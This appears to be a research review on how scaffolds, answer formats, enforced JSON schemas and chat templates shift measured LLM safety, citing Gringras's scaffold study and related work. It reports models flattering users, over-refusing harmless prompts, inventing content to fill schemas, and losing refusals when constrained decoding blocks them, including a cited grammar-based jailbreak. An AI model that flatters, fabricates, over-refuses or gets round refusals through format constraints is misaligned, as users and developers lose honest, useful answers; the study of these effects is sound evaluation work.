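On the sycophancy items, map-reduce has a near-zero average effect, but Opus 4.6 gives far fewer non-flattering answers under it and Llama 4 gives far more. Without a scaffold, Opus 4.6 gives non-flattering answers 49.0 percent of the time and Llama 4 does so 11.0 percent of the time. Inside map-reduce, the rates are 32.2 and 29.8 percent, so the gap shrinks from 38 points to 2.4. The scaffold may be better described as pulling both models towards a similar rate than as making one worse and the other better.

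More random answers could explain part of Llama 4's rise. These items typically offer two answers, so a scaffold that only made the model's choices more random would raise a score of 11 percent towards 50. Randomness can't explain the change in Opus's score, which starts at almost exactly 50 percent and moves away from it.

A better clue comes from the sub-questions. A sycophancy item usually opens with the user's self-description, which may include a political leaning, and then asks for the model's opinion on something related. Sometimes the splitting call carries the leaning or other opinions over into a sub-question, and sometimes it drops them. Across five models and 2,483 pairs of model and item, Gringras found that the final answer flattered the user:

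- 60.3 percent of the time when no such detail appeared in the sub-questions,
- 70.8 percent of the time when one did,
- 85.3 percent of the time when two or more did.

When asked directly, the same models flatter the user about 66 percent of the time. Map-reduce therefore seems to reduce flattery when the split removes the user's opinions and to increase it when the split keeps them. Details such as the user's name, job or home town made no clear difference. Dropping part of the item can help here, although on BBQ it removes the correct answer.

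In an earlier version of the paper, the user's opinions got into the sub-questions on 50.4 percent of the items for Opus and 25.8 percent for Llama 4. This difference does not fully explain why Opus does worse. Opus gave non-flattering answers on 46.0 percent of the items where no opinion got through and 18.7 percent of those where one did. If it had passed on opinions only as often as Llama 4, its overall score would have been about 39 percent, still 10 points below its direct score. If Llama 4 had passed on opinions as often as Opus, it would have scored about 24 percent, still well above its direct score of 11 percent.

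Most of the difference in direction therefore comes from where the two models started. The bare Opus model receives the user's opinions in full and resists them about half the time, and it is unclear why it resists them so much less once they have passed through a sub-question. The worker may answer what a person with those views would think, and the merging call may then treat that reply as evidence about the question, but nobody has tested this. Gringras calls the analysis exploratory, and another possible explanation is that the splitting call repeats opinions more often on items where they are hardest to ignore.

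### Requests with no options to lose

The refusal items have no list of answers attached, so whatever map-reduce does to them, it doesn't do it by removing options.

Llama 4 refuses 94.4 percent of the 125 unsafe prompts (118) when asked directly and 83.2 percent (104) under map-reduce. GPT-5.2 changes mainly in how it handles harmless prompts. It refuses 57.1 percent of them when asked directly and 37.1 percent under map-reduce, a large gain in usefulness.

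These changes push the score in opposite directions, and safe prompts outnumber unsafe ones three to one. The average fall in over-refusal, 13.7 points, should by itself raise the score by about 10 points. The actual gain is 8.4, so refusals of unsafe prompts must have fallen too, by roughly 7 points. The missing replies make that estimate rough, but the score on this test rose even as refusals of unsafe prompts fell.

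In another exploratory analysis, Gringras compared the refusal rates of the worker calls and the final answers for three models (DeepSeek, Opus and GPT-5.2). On borderline requests, the workers' refusal rate was only 6 to 10 percent of the final rate. Nearly all the refusals happened in the merging call, where the full request was visible again. On clear-cut requests, the workers refused more often, at 66 percent of the final rate for DeepSeek, 78 percent for Opus and 129 percent for GPT-5.2.

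This fits the idea that a fragment of a borderline request often looks innocent. If so, most of the protection comes from the merging call, and a product whose final step only pastes the workers' replies together would lose it. Gringras didn't test such a product. He also counted refusals without grading how harmful the other answers were, so Llama 4 didn't necessarily give usable instructions in all 14 cases where a refusal was missing.

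ReAct's small average loss comes almost entirely from the refusal items, while the critic hardly changes the score on them. Gringras had expected the critic to make models more cautious, and over-refusal rose from 30.9 to 32.0 percent, but a difference that small could be chance.

### How far the results carry

Three of the four safety tests are multiple-choice, so the losses on TruthfulQA and BBQ are better evidence of what happens when a scaffold removes part of a question than of how often a customer would get a biased or false answer. The refusal results don't have this weakness, but they come from only 125 unsafe prompts per model.

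The near-zero result for ReAct may not hold for agents with web search or email, because the version Gringras tested had no external tools. It couldn't retrieve a misleading document or send anything. None of the tests covers the most serious risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

A configuration error also capped replies at 1,024 tokens in every set-up, although the plan had allowed the scaffolds twice that. This matters most for Gemini, whose final call ran to at least 1,000 tokens in 42 percent of the refusal responses with logs. Many of those were probably cut short, and a judge may read a truncated reply differently from a finished one.

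Gringras wrote the test pipeline largely with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the six models tested. Small choices about prompts and answer formats could have favored it, but Opus still had the largest overall loss of the six under map-reduce. Without Opus, the average loss under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points and remains highly significant, while the small losses under ReAct and the critic are no longer distinguishable from zero. In the February post, Gringras says that the strongest validation would be a replication with a pipeline built on a different model.

 

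No such replication seems to have appeared by December 2026, and all six models now have successors. The nearest independent evidence concerns accuracy, not safety. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared models that answer alone with models that delegate to others, using questions about events before and after the end of the models' training data. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy. When a question depended on information the delegating model didn't have, delegation could make accuracy much worse, while the same model did much better using the tools itself. Stojanovska and colleagues conclude that successful delegation depends partly on how well the models pass information to one another, and Gringras's map-reduce also fails at that step.

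Splitting up the work doesn't have to reduce safety. Rosser and Foerster built *AgentBreeder* (2025), a program that generates many multi-agent scaffolds, tests them and keeps varying the best. When it selected for safety as well as ability, safety scores rose by an average of 79.4 percent with no loss of capability. Scaffolds picked for their test scores will tend to do well on similar tests, so the gain in a real product could be smaller. The program also found weak scaffolds when it was set to look for them. Gringras's map-reduce was a default that nobody had tuned to be safer or weaker. An early version of the paper reports that the ready-made map-reduce in LangChain, a popular toolkit, lost only 4 points in a trial on 50 items, but that is a difference of two answers, too few to show that the ready-made version is any safer.

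## Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question

Map-reduce hides the answer options from its workers and also rewrites the question, so its losses don't show the effect of removing the options alone. A tester can measure that effect by asking each question twice, once with the options and once without.

In the multiple-choice version, the model picks a letter from a list of options, while in the open-ended version it has to write an answer. For the question about the plumber and the violinist who shared a taxi, removing the list removes the option "cannot be determined", though the model can still give that answer. It also removes the wrong options, or *distractors*. On TruthfulQA these include popular misconceptions, so removing them may help, because the prompt no longer contains the myth. On an ordinary exam question, the list contains the right answer, so removing it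 takes away a useful hint. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reviews evidence that models can exploit the list itself and sometimes succeed by picking the least incorrect option.

The scoring changes too, from extracting a letter to having a judge model read free text, so the two scores estimate different probabilities:

multiple-choice score = P(extracted letter matches the key | question and options)

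open-ended score = P(judge labels the reply safe | question alone)

A model's results can differ between the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question because of what the model reads, what it is allowed to reply or how the scorer treats the reply.

### The first comparisons

Multiple choice became common in safety testing largely because it can be scored quickly and cheaply. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) built *SafetyBench*, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English across seven categories, and tested 25 models on it. They considered manual scoring too slow and costly, and few automatic classifiers were accurate across many kinds of safety problem. One question asks which actions are safe if you see a dog foaming at the mouth. A model that answers it correctly can recognise safe behaviour, which is a different skill from declining a harmful request.

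A later version of *SafetyBench* adds evidence that models with better multiple-choice scores also tend to write safer text. This correlation does not show that models score equally well in both formats, because it would be just as strong if every model scored 20 points higher in one of them.

*Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that models did much worse on multiple-choice safety questions than on open-ended versions of the same questions. It tested 14 models on questions about fairness, personal harm, the law, privacy and social ethics. On average, GPT-4 judged 94.7 percent of the open-ended answers safe, while the average multiple-choice score was 50.9 percent. Baichuan2-13B scored 100 percent on the open-ended questions and 45.3 percent on the multiple-choice versions. As a control, the same models answered 100 science questions in both forms. They averaged 81.5 percent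 on the open-ended versions and 76.2 percent on the multiple-choice ones, so most of them could handle multiple-choice questions in general.

Wang and colleagues think "fake alignment" occurs because safety training taught the models what a safe answer to an open question looks like, without teaching them to tell a safe answer from an unsafe one. Despite the name, this explanation doesn't involve deliberate pretence. To test it, they fine-tuned two models to give the correct options as their answers to the open questions. Both models then scored 100 percent on those questions but still mostly failed to pick the right answers in the multiple-choice versions, where one rose from 17.3 to 29.3 percent and the other fell from 10.7 to 6.7.

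The 44-point gap is probably too large, though, because the multiple-choice safety questions were scored more strictly than the open-ended ones. Wang and colleagues repeated each multiple-choice safety question with the options reordered and counted it as correct only if the model chose correctly every time. A model that always picks the first of two options would get about half the questions right in a single run but none under this rule. Wang and colleagues don't describe the same rule for the science questions, so the control can't be used to estimate how much the rule lowered the safety scores. The published percentages also imply that there were only 15 safety questions per topic.

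*SG-Bench* (2024), from Mou and colleagues, covered more kinds of task. It compared open replies with multiple-choice questions and direct judgements of whether something is safe. Most models again did worse at recognising unsafe content than at writing safe replies.

### A matched experiment on newer models

Gringras made a more careful comparison with all the models from his main study except Gemini 3 Pro. He prepared 220 items in both formats and ran each version as a direct call and through a scaffold in which several calls each received the full question and a final call combined their answers. The five models produced 4,400 records in total. The items came from three of the safety tests, from the AI-facts control, and from MMLU, a general-knowledge test made of exam questions. Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended answers.

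| Test | Items | Multiple-choice (%) | Open-ended (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| AI facts (control) | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

With 700 replies per format, the sycophancy gap is 137 replies, which is hard to dismiss. On BBQ, wrong answers fall from 34 in 600 to 5 in 600. The TruthfulQA result is less certain because its gap is only 17 replies in 300. Two questions that every model got wrong in one format and right in the other would more than account for it. The control differs by only one reply between formats, but it has just ten questions, so it can't establish that format makes no difference to factual answers.

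An early version of the paper put the BBQ gap at 16.2 points. The open-ended score was already 99.2 percent in that version. The correction came entirely from the multiple-choice score, which rose from about 83 percent to 94.3 percent, a large change for a format that is supposed to be easy to score.

On MMLU, by contrast, models score higher with multiple choice, as you might expect when the list contains the answer. In the early version, Gringras reports 32 cases in which a model picked the right option from the list but wrote a wrong answer without it. None was a refusal. Part of the gap comes from questions that were damaged by removing the list. Three of the 50 still contained phrases such as "of the following solutions", and another 18 became vaguer. On the remaining 29, the advantage of multiple choice shrinks from 9.2 to 6.0 points.

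### A different winner in each format

The gap in sycophancy between multiple-choice and open-ended questions varies widely between models. GPT-5.2 avoids sycophancy in 57.1 percent of its multiple-choice replies and 60.0 percent of its open-ended ones, a gap of 2.9 points. Opus 4.6 goes from 42.1 to 75.0 percent, a gap of 32.9 points. A company looking for the less sycophantic of the two would pick GPT-5.2 based on the multiple-choice results and Opus 4.6 based on the open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 is the exception, since every other model has a gap of at least 14.3 points.

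The ranking can change even within one format. On the 500 multiple-choice sycophancy items of the main scaffold study, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 49.0 to 42.5 percent when Gringras called both directly. On the 70 matched items, with direct and scaffolded replies combined, GPT-5.2 leads by 15 points. The order of these two models therefore also depends on the items, the set-up or both, and it would be rash to call either one less sycophantic without describing the test.

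### Where the extra points may come from

On the multiple-choice sycophancy items, the model must take a side, and one of the options is the flattering answer. In an open-ended reply, it can set out both views. The judge rates these replies on a five-point scale from agreement with the user to independence, and a balanced reply can count as non-sycophantic.

This freedom may account for much of the gap. In an audit of 20 open replies that had passed as non-sycophantic, 13 took an independent position, five gave a balanced analysis and two were diplomatic hedges. If that sample is typical, replies without a clear position make up 35 percent of the passes, or about 19 of the 53 points, which is almost as large as the whole 19.6-point gap. An estimate from 20 replies is very rough, and a model that wrote a balanced reply might still have resisted the user if forced to choose. In the early version,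 Gringras attributes the gap more to the visible flattering option. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it has no version that lists the options but accepts a free reply.

A lenient judge is unlikely to explain the whole gap on sycophancy. About 37 percent of the passes would have to be mistakes for the gap to vanish, and the audit found one clear mistake in 20, a reply that agreed with the user but passed as independent.

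The evidence on BBQ is weaker. An audit of 30 open replies labeled "safe" found no lenient labels, but the BBQ gap is so small that it would disappear if 5 percent of the "safe" labels on open replies were wrong. At that error rate, a random sample of 30 would contain no mistakes about one time in five. Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, did both audits. The early version also cited GPT-5.2's rescoring of 200 replies as a check on the open-ended judge, but according to the October revision, those replies came from the main scaffold study. Gringras now says that a blinded human rescoring would be a stronger check.

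Evasion doesn't seem to explain the open-ended results. A classifier labelled 53.3 percent of the 600 open BBQ replies as hedged, which matches the share of items (32 of 60) where the scene doesn't settle the question and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The classifier found no replies that avoided the scene with generic safety language. Length doesn't explain the sycophancy scores either. Flattering and non-flattering open replies both averaged about 2,670 characters, with a difference of only 12, so the models weren't passing by writing very little. These checks are evidence against terse or empty answers, but they don't show that the judge labelled the long answers correctly.

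In a small pilot, Gringras also had GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek answer ten BBQ items in free text, with an instruction to choose one of the people described. GPT-5.2 gave eight safe answers and DeepSeek four, although all 20 of their free-text answers had been safe without that instruction. In multiple-choice form, with "unknown" as an option, GPT-5.2 had given seven safe answers and DeepSeek eight. This suggests that DeepSeek in particular relies on being able to say that it can't tell. But Gringras had selected the items using earlier multiple-choice results, and the judge counted a justified refusal to choose as safe, so the pilot doesn't measure how biased the models are when they have to pick someone.

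The 19.6-point gap is therefore a difference between two complete procedures, each with its own prompt, range of possible replies and scorer. It would be a mistake to treat either 53.3 percent or 33.7 percent as the models' true resistance to flattery and the other as an error. The drop on MMLU doesn't settle the matter, because the judge uses a separate rubric for each test and could score leniently on one and strictly on another.

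### Why BBQ improves here and gets worse under map-reduce

BBQ scores rise by 4.8 points when the answer options are removed from the question. They fall by 8.3 points under map-reduce, where workers rarely receive the options, so hiding the options seems to have opposite effects in the two experiments.

In the open-ended version, the model reads the whole story about the taxi and doesn't have to choose from a list. It can answer "it doesn't say who left without paying", which the judge accepts. Under map-reduce, the merging call still has to pick a letter, and its input includes the workers' misleading replies to reworded fragments.

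In the early version, Gringras drew a stronger conclusion, that the format and not the scaffold was responsible for the map-reduce loss. His evidence was that, within each format, the scaffolded set-up typically scored within 2 points of the direct call. But every call in that set-up received the full question, including any answer options. The result suggests that using several calls does little harm when each one receives the full question. Gringras acknowledges in the October revision that it can't show what happens when the scaffold splits the question and drops the options.

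### Lists without a safe answer

BBQ always offers "unknown" or an equivalent option. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) tested 14 models and found that some which refuse a harmful open-ended request will choose a harmful answer when the list contains no way to refuse. This matters for ordinary products because software often asks a model to choose from a menu. If the property company's assistant can only choose between "send now", "send later" and "edit and send", it cannot refuse to send the fake bank email, even though its developers would want it to.

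WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and testers may read a high score as a sign of higher risk. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) argues that such a score can measure whether a model retrieves the knowledge but not whether it would refuse an open-ended request for it. Two models with the same score could therefore behave very differently in a chat if only one of them refuses to explain what it knows.

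Gringras recommends that testers publish both a multiple-choice and an open-ended score for every safety benchmark. The open-ended score is probably the closer guide for a product where people type freely, and the multiple-choice score for one that makes the model pick from a menu. The open-ended version takes more work to produce. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, who worked on open-ended testing at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, found that it gives a much fuller picture of what a model can do, but that the questions are hard to write and the answers are hard to grade automatically.

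## Required output formats and chat templates

Many products require replies in a fixed form. An extreme case is a list of allowed answers that includes no way to refuse. Developers can ask for the format, choose a model trained to follow formats, or run software that enforces the format while the model writes. Enforcement leaves the model much less room to refuse than a request does.

### Asking, training and enforcing

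A developer can ask for JSON by putting the schema in the prompt, but this can fail completely when the schema is long. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models a financial reporting schema with 369 fields, and none of the replies was valid. However, because nothing forces the model to follow the schema, it can also refuse the request for the fake bank email in plain English, and then no email is sent.

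Training makes models better at following a schema but not perfect. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), a version of GPT-4o trained on complicated schemas matched them 93 percent of the time in the company's own test, while an older GPT-4 did so less than 40 percent of the time. When OpenAI also enforced the schema, the figure rose to 100 percent.

Enforcement of an output format can be loose or strict. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees only that the reply is valid JSON, so a model could still add a "refusal" field that the developer didn't plan for. The stricter feature allows only the fields in the schema.

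Products often combine these methods. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that when a developer turns on enforcement for a Claude model, the company also adds a system prompt describing the expected format. A tester who compares replies with the feature on and off therefore changes both the model's input and the rules for its output, and can't tell which change caused a difference.

### What enforcement does to a refusal

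Software enforces an output schema through *constrained decoding*, which *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes as a loop. The software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema, and the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then sets the probability of each disallowed token to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, and picks a token. The loop repeats with that token added to the output.

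Write p(v) for the model's own probability of token v at this point in the reply, and A for the set of allowed tokens. The enforced probability q(v) is then:

q(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(u) over all tokens u in A), if v is in A

q(v) = 0, if v is not in A

Suppose the model has just read the request for the bank email. It assigns a probability of 0.90 to "I", the first word of "I can't help with that", 0.06 to an opening brace and 0.04 to everything else. If the schema allows only the brace, the software sets the other probabilities to zero and divides the brace's 0.06 by 0.06, which raises it to 1. The result would be the same if the model had originally given the brace a probability of one in a million.

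The model can still refuse after it writes the opening brace. The field names and the tenant's address come next, followed by the body, which is free text. Almost any token is allowed there, so the model can write "I can't write this message." Enforcing the format delays the refusal to a point where the text so far looks like the start of an email. We can't calculate from the formula how much less likely a refusal is at that point. If the model does refuse there and nobody checks the body, the tenant gets a confusing email but doesn't give away her card number.

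A model that must answer with a label from a closed list has no chance to refuse later in its output. Suppose the only labels are "send now" and "send later", and the model gives 97 percent probability to replies outside the list, 2 percent to "send now" and 1 percent to "send later". Rescaling the two labels' probabilities to add up to 100 percent gives "send now" 67 percent and "send later" 33 percent. Anyone who looks only at the output will see a fairly clear preference for sending now, even though the model gave the two labels a combined probability of only 3 percent before rescaling.

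Adding a harmless label helps, but rescaling probabilities at each step can still distort the result. Suppose the labels are "send now" and "hold draft", and the model gives "send" and "hold" a probability of 0.50 each as the first word. After "send", it gives "nothing" 0.98 and "now" 0.02. After "hold", it always writes "draft". Without enforcement, the model would write "send now" 1 percent of the time and "hold draft" 50 percent, so "send now" would make up about 2 percent of the permitted answers. With enforcement, it writes "send now" half the time, because the software accepts "send" as a valid start and then blocks "nothing", leaving only "now".

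Field order matters for a similar reason, because each token depends on the ones before it. A field for declining is most useful if the model fills it in before writing the email. Anthropic's feature puts required fields before optional ones, whatever order the developer wrote them in. An optional "declined" field would therefore come after a required body, and the model may already have written the fraudulent email by then. OpenAI's feature keeps the schema's order and makes every field required, though a developer can allow an empty value (null). With that feature, putting a decision field first and allowing the body to be null would let the model decline before writing the email.

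### How providers let a model decline

Commercial providers use other safeguards alongside the schema. OpenAI, for example, gives refusals their own field and tells developers to check why a reply ended, because a content filter or length limit can cut the reply off and leave incomplete JSON.

Anthropic's interface marks a refusal with a *stop reason*, a code for why the model stopped writing, and gives details of the policy category behind the refusal. The refusal message takes precedence over the schema, so the text may not be JSON. The web request still counts as a success, and Anthropic warns that a company that monitors only its error rate won't notice refusals. Sending the same request to the same model again usually produces another refusal, so a program that retries after unreadable output will mostly waste money.

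Google returns codes when its filters block a prompt or a reply. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the reason given for a blocked prompt may be prohibited content or an unspecified cause. For a blocked reply, Google gives the cause in a finish reason and a set of safety ratings. The adjustable filters are off by default, but according to Google's *Safety settings*, the company always blocks some core harms, such as content that endangers children.

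Gemini can decline the bank email in its own words without triggering a filter, and a developer who checks only for blocked prompts and replies will miss that refusal. The schema should therefore let the model refuse. Google's *Structured outputs* includes an example in which the model chooses between two sets of fields, one for spam and one for everything else. A developer could similarly let the model choose between a finished email and a reason for declining.

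These refusal channels are for unsafe requests, not for harmless questions that the model lacks the information to answer. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema and may invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema. The company suggests telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence in such cases. If the developer uses a fixed label instead, the program should ignore capitalisation when checking for it, because Anthropic's feature can return "Cannot Determine" for "Cannot determine".

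A schema can also cause a refusal. Anthropic says that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may lead the model to decline, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. OpenAI's 2024 announcement suggested including such a reasoning field to improve answers. If a developer reused that OpenAI schema with an Anthropic model, the assistant could sometimes refuse to write the wasp notice.

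An open model run with a constrained-decoding tool has none of these extra channels by default. The tool allows only output that fits the schema, so the model can't give a refusal if the schema has no place for one.

### The missing experiment

The obvious way to measure all this is to take a set of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, then send each one three times: for an answer in plain text, with a request for JSON, and with enforced JSON. The tester would count refusals and harmful answers separately in each format. There seems to be no published study of ordinary use that does this. (People can also abuse output constraints on purpose, and Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, found that further safety training can restore the lost protection.)

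The nearest substitute is a study of honesty, *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), which gave 13 models questions they couldn't answer. In one set, a social media post has 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the text of the replies is missing, and the model is asked how people reacted. The honest answer is that nobody can tell. *PhantomFill* compared three output formats: a few sentences of prose, JSON in which every field could hold "insufficient evidence" or null, and JSON in which the model had to choose a sentiment, list themes and quote a typical reaction. The table gives the percentage of responses with invented content for seven of the models.

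| Model | Plain text | JSON with a way out | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |

The other six models, all open, invented content at least 92 percent of the time in every format.

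Usman concludes that the format itself causes models to make things up. That seems right for GPT-5.5, where the change is very large. Most of the other models were already inventing reactions in plain text, so the format could add little. Across all 13 models, the average rate of invented reactions rises from 75 percent in plain text to 85 percent in JSON without a way out. Without GPT-5.5, it rises only from 81 to 84 percent.

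The 100 percent figure also needs care because, if the permitted sentiments don't include "unknown", every reply that follows the schema contains an invented sentiment. The last column therefore mostly measures whether a model will break the format rather than invent a sentiment. Haiku broke it in all 40 of its runs, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Opus broke it in 39 of 53 runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The scoring method also differed by format, since a judge model read the prose while a program checked the JSON. A second judge agreed with the first 93 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.61.

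Usman's second set of questions gives better evidence on the difference between free text and labels. It used 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's sentiment from a closed list, list the complaints and give a representative quote. It invented the sentiment on all 20 tickets and complaints on three, but in the same replies it wrote in the free-text quote field that no quote was available. You would expect this pattern from the arithmetic of constrained decoding, although here Usman had only requested the format. When the transcript was present, all four of the commercial models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't just being cautious about the form.

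The Claude models invented nothing on the untranscribed tickets in any format. When the format required specific fields, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. Strict enforcement of the required format would block both responses. Anthropic's refusal channel might not help, because it exists for safety refusals and a missing transcript isn't a safety problem.

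Usman enforced the format on only five small open models, again using the post with the missing replies. The schema allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer, but all five models invented content in all 40 of their runs. None used that label for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. Two used it 12 times in total for a less important field, the level of controversy, so they were able to produce it. This is good evidence that adding the label doesn't make a weak model use it, but the same five models had invented content 82 to 100 percent of the time in plain text, so it is poor evidence that enforcement made them less honest.

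Instructions didn't reliably stop models from inventing content. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment, then gave them the JSON format with no option to decline. Four invented content as before. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, went from inventing content 100 percent of the time to never doing so, because it returned null everywhere. These results are rough, with only ten runs per model.

Usman also ran the commercial models through the companies' command-line coding tools, which are themselves scaffolds. None of the study's questions were harmful. Safety training may well make a model refuse fraud more persistently than it declines to guess the mood of a crowd, so GPT-5.5's results don't show that it would write the bank email in JSON.

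### Unsafe food orders

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) isolates the effect of schema enforcement more cleanly. Four open models turned 300 restaurant orders into JSON, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the same prompt plus enforcement. Some of the orders should not go through. For example, if a customer with a peanut allergy asks for satay noodles, the model should reject the order for safety. The schema has one status for safety rejections and another for asking the customer to clarify.

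If enforcement generally made models too compliant, they should have accepted more of these orders. They accepted slightly fewer.

| Model | Requested JSON (% unsafe) | Enforced JSON (% unsafe) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0 | 14.3 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3 | 8.3 | −5.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.0 | 41.7 | −3.3 |

The changes for Llama and Gemma are statistically significant. However, "unsafe" here includes accepting an item or topping that the restaurant doesn't sell, such as pineapple on a burger, and most of the improvement comes from those orders. Enforcing JSON made practically no difference for orders that conflict with an allergy, the category that matters most for safety. The four models together wrongly accepted 44 of 120 such orders with requested JSON and 43 of 120 with enforced JSON.

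Enforcing the output format made some decisions worse. Llama correctly handled 29 of 30 orders that conflicted with a diet when Li only requested the format, but 23 of 30 when Li enforced it.

Li's experiment has no plain-text condition, and its schema always lets the model refuse, so it can't show the effect of moving from conversation to JSON or of using a schema that leaves no room for refusal. It also doesn't test malicious requests, since the customer who orders satay noodles means no harm. The experiment does make it unlikely that blocking invalid tokens does much harm by itself when the model can decline within the schema.

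*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories swayed eight models when they had to approve or deny a request, using both JSON and free text. The stories shifted the outcome by −0.5 percentage points in JSON and −0.8 in free text. Neither shift is distinguishable from zero, but the 95 percent intervals extend roughly three to four points on either side, so a small effect is still possible. "Approve" and "deny" cover the likely answers, so limiting the models to those two options excluded nothing important.

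### Why accuracy studies can't fill the gap

Many more researchers have measured whether formats make models less accurate, and their results conflict. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that most of the loss in open models came from asking for the format rather than enforcing it, and that most recent closed models lost little or nothing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found nearly the opposite in three open models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. An early, impossibly low score for the Qwen model came from cutting off its reasoning. Geng and colleagues report that enforcement improved accuracy by up to 4 percent.

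Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on tasks such as reading prices from a receipt, where a badly formed value counts as an error. Enforcing the format helps with such errors, and it raised the share of valid replies to 100 percent for every model. But it didn't supply missing content. When one model had to send an email under enforcement, it wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body, and the scoring program gave it full marks because all the required fields were present.

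Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, had Qwen3-8B review its own wrong answers, either in free text or in a format that forced it to choose one of five error types. Accuracy was 50 percent with free text and 38 percent with the forced choice, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.059). In the first round of forced choices, the model selected a formatting mismatch in 96 of 100 cases, and it often repeated that diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. Zhou calls the loss an "alignment tax", but the questions were ordinary factual ones unrelated to safety.

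These studies show that enforcing an output format can change what a model writes as well as how the reply is laid out, but they did not measure refusals or harmful answers. A model that makes more arithmetic errors in JSON won't necessarily commit more fraud when using it, and a model that reads receipts better won't necessarily refuse more.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Research on where in a reply safety training has its effect still gives reason to worry about enforced formats and harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models. On harmful requests, the two differed most in the probabilities they assigned to the first few tokens of the reply, and much less in those they assigned to later tokens.

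Qi and colleagues also started a base model's reply with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The base model had no safety training, but it usually went on to refuse, because text that begins this way tends to continue as a refusal. For Llama 2 7B, starting the reply with "I cannot" cut the harm rate from about 69 percent to 16 percent. On this account, much of what safety training adds is a tendency to start with such phrases.

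An enforced schema puts a brace where those words would go. In the toy case, the model gave "I" a probability of 0.90. If most of its safety training works through that one choice, a later refusal inside the body could be much less likely. This is only a prediction, though a plausible one. GPT-5.5's quote field shows that a model can decline well into a structured reply, at least when it declines because information is missing. The models that Qi and colleagues studied are also old by now. Many current models reason before they answer, and may decide to refuse before they write the first token of the JSON. Lee and colleagues found that letting a model think first recovers much of the accuracy it loses to a format, but they didn't test whether refusals recover too.

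Training can extend the protection further into the reply. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal. The model became harder to manipulate into giving harmful answers, which suggests that the usual training data causes the protection to be concentrated in the first tokens, and that this is avoidable.

### The markers before the reply

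Just before the first token of the reply, the chat template inserts markers that close the user's message and open the model's turn. These markers are the same for every request, so they don't indicate whether a request is harmful. But the model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches them, and it can use their positions to combine information from the request.

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that safety-trained models rely heavily on the chat template region. On harmful requests, the models' attention shifted from the words of the request towards the template. When the researchers altered the internal signals at the template positions, the models' refusals changed, so the link is more than a correlation. Leong and colleagues argue that safety would be more robust if it depended less on these few positions.

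The template is therefore a part of the safety system that an ordinary developer can easily break by accident. Commercial interfaces apply the correct markers themselves, but someone who runs an open model has to make sure the software uses the right ones. A mistake may not be obvious, since the model can still produce fluent text. Leong and colleagues intervened inside the model, which isn't the same as leaving out a marker, so we can't use their findings to estimate how many refusals would be lost through a particular formatting mistake. Measuring that would require running the same prompts with the correct template and the faulty one.

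Templates also matter when a company *fine-tunes* a model (continues training it on the company's own examples). Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when every example is harmless. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that how much refusals weaken depends on the prompt templates used in training and in deployment. Their definition of "template" includes a system prompt that tells the model to be safe, as well as the markers around the messages.

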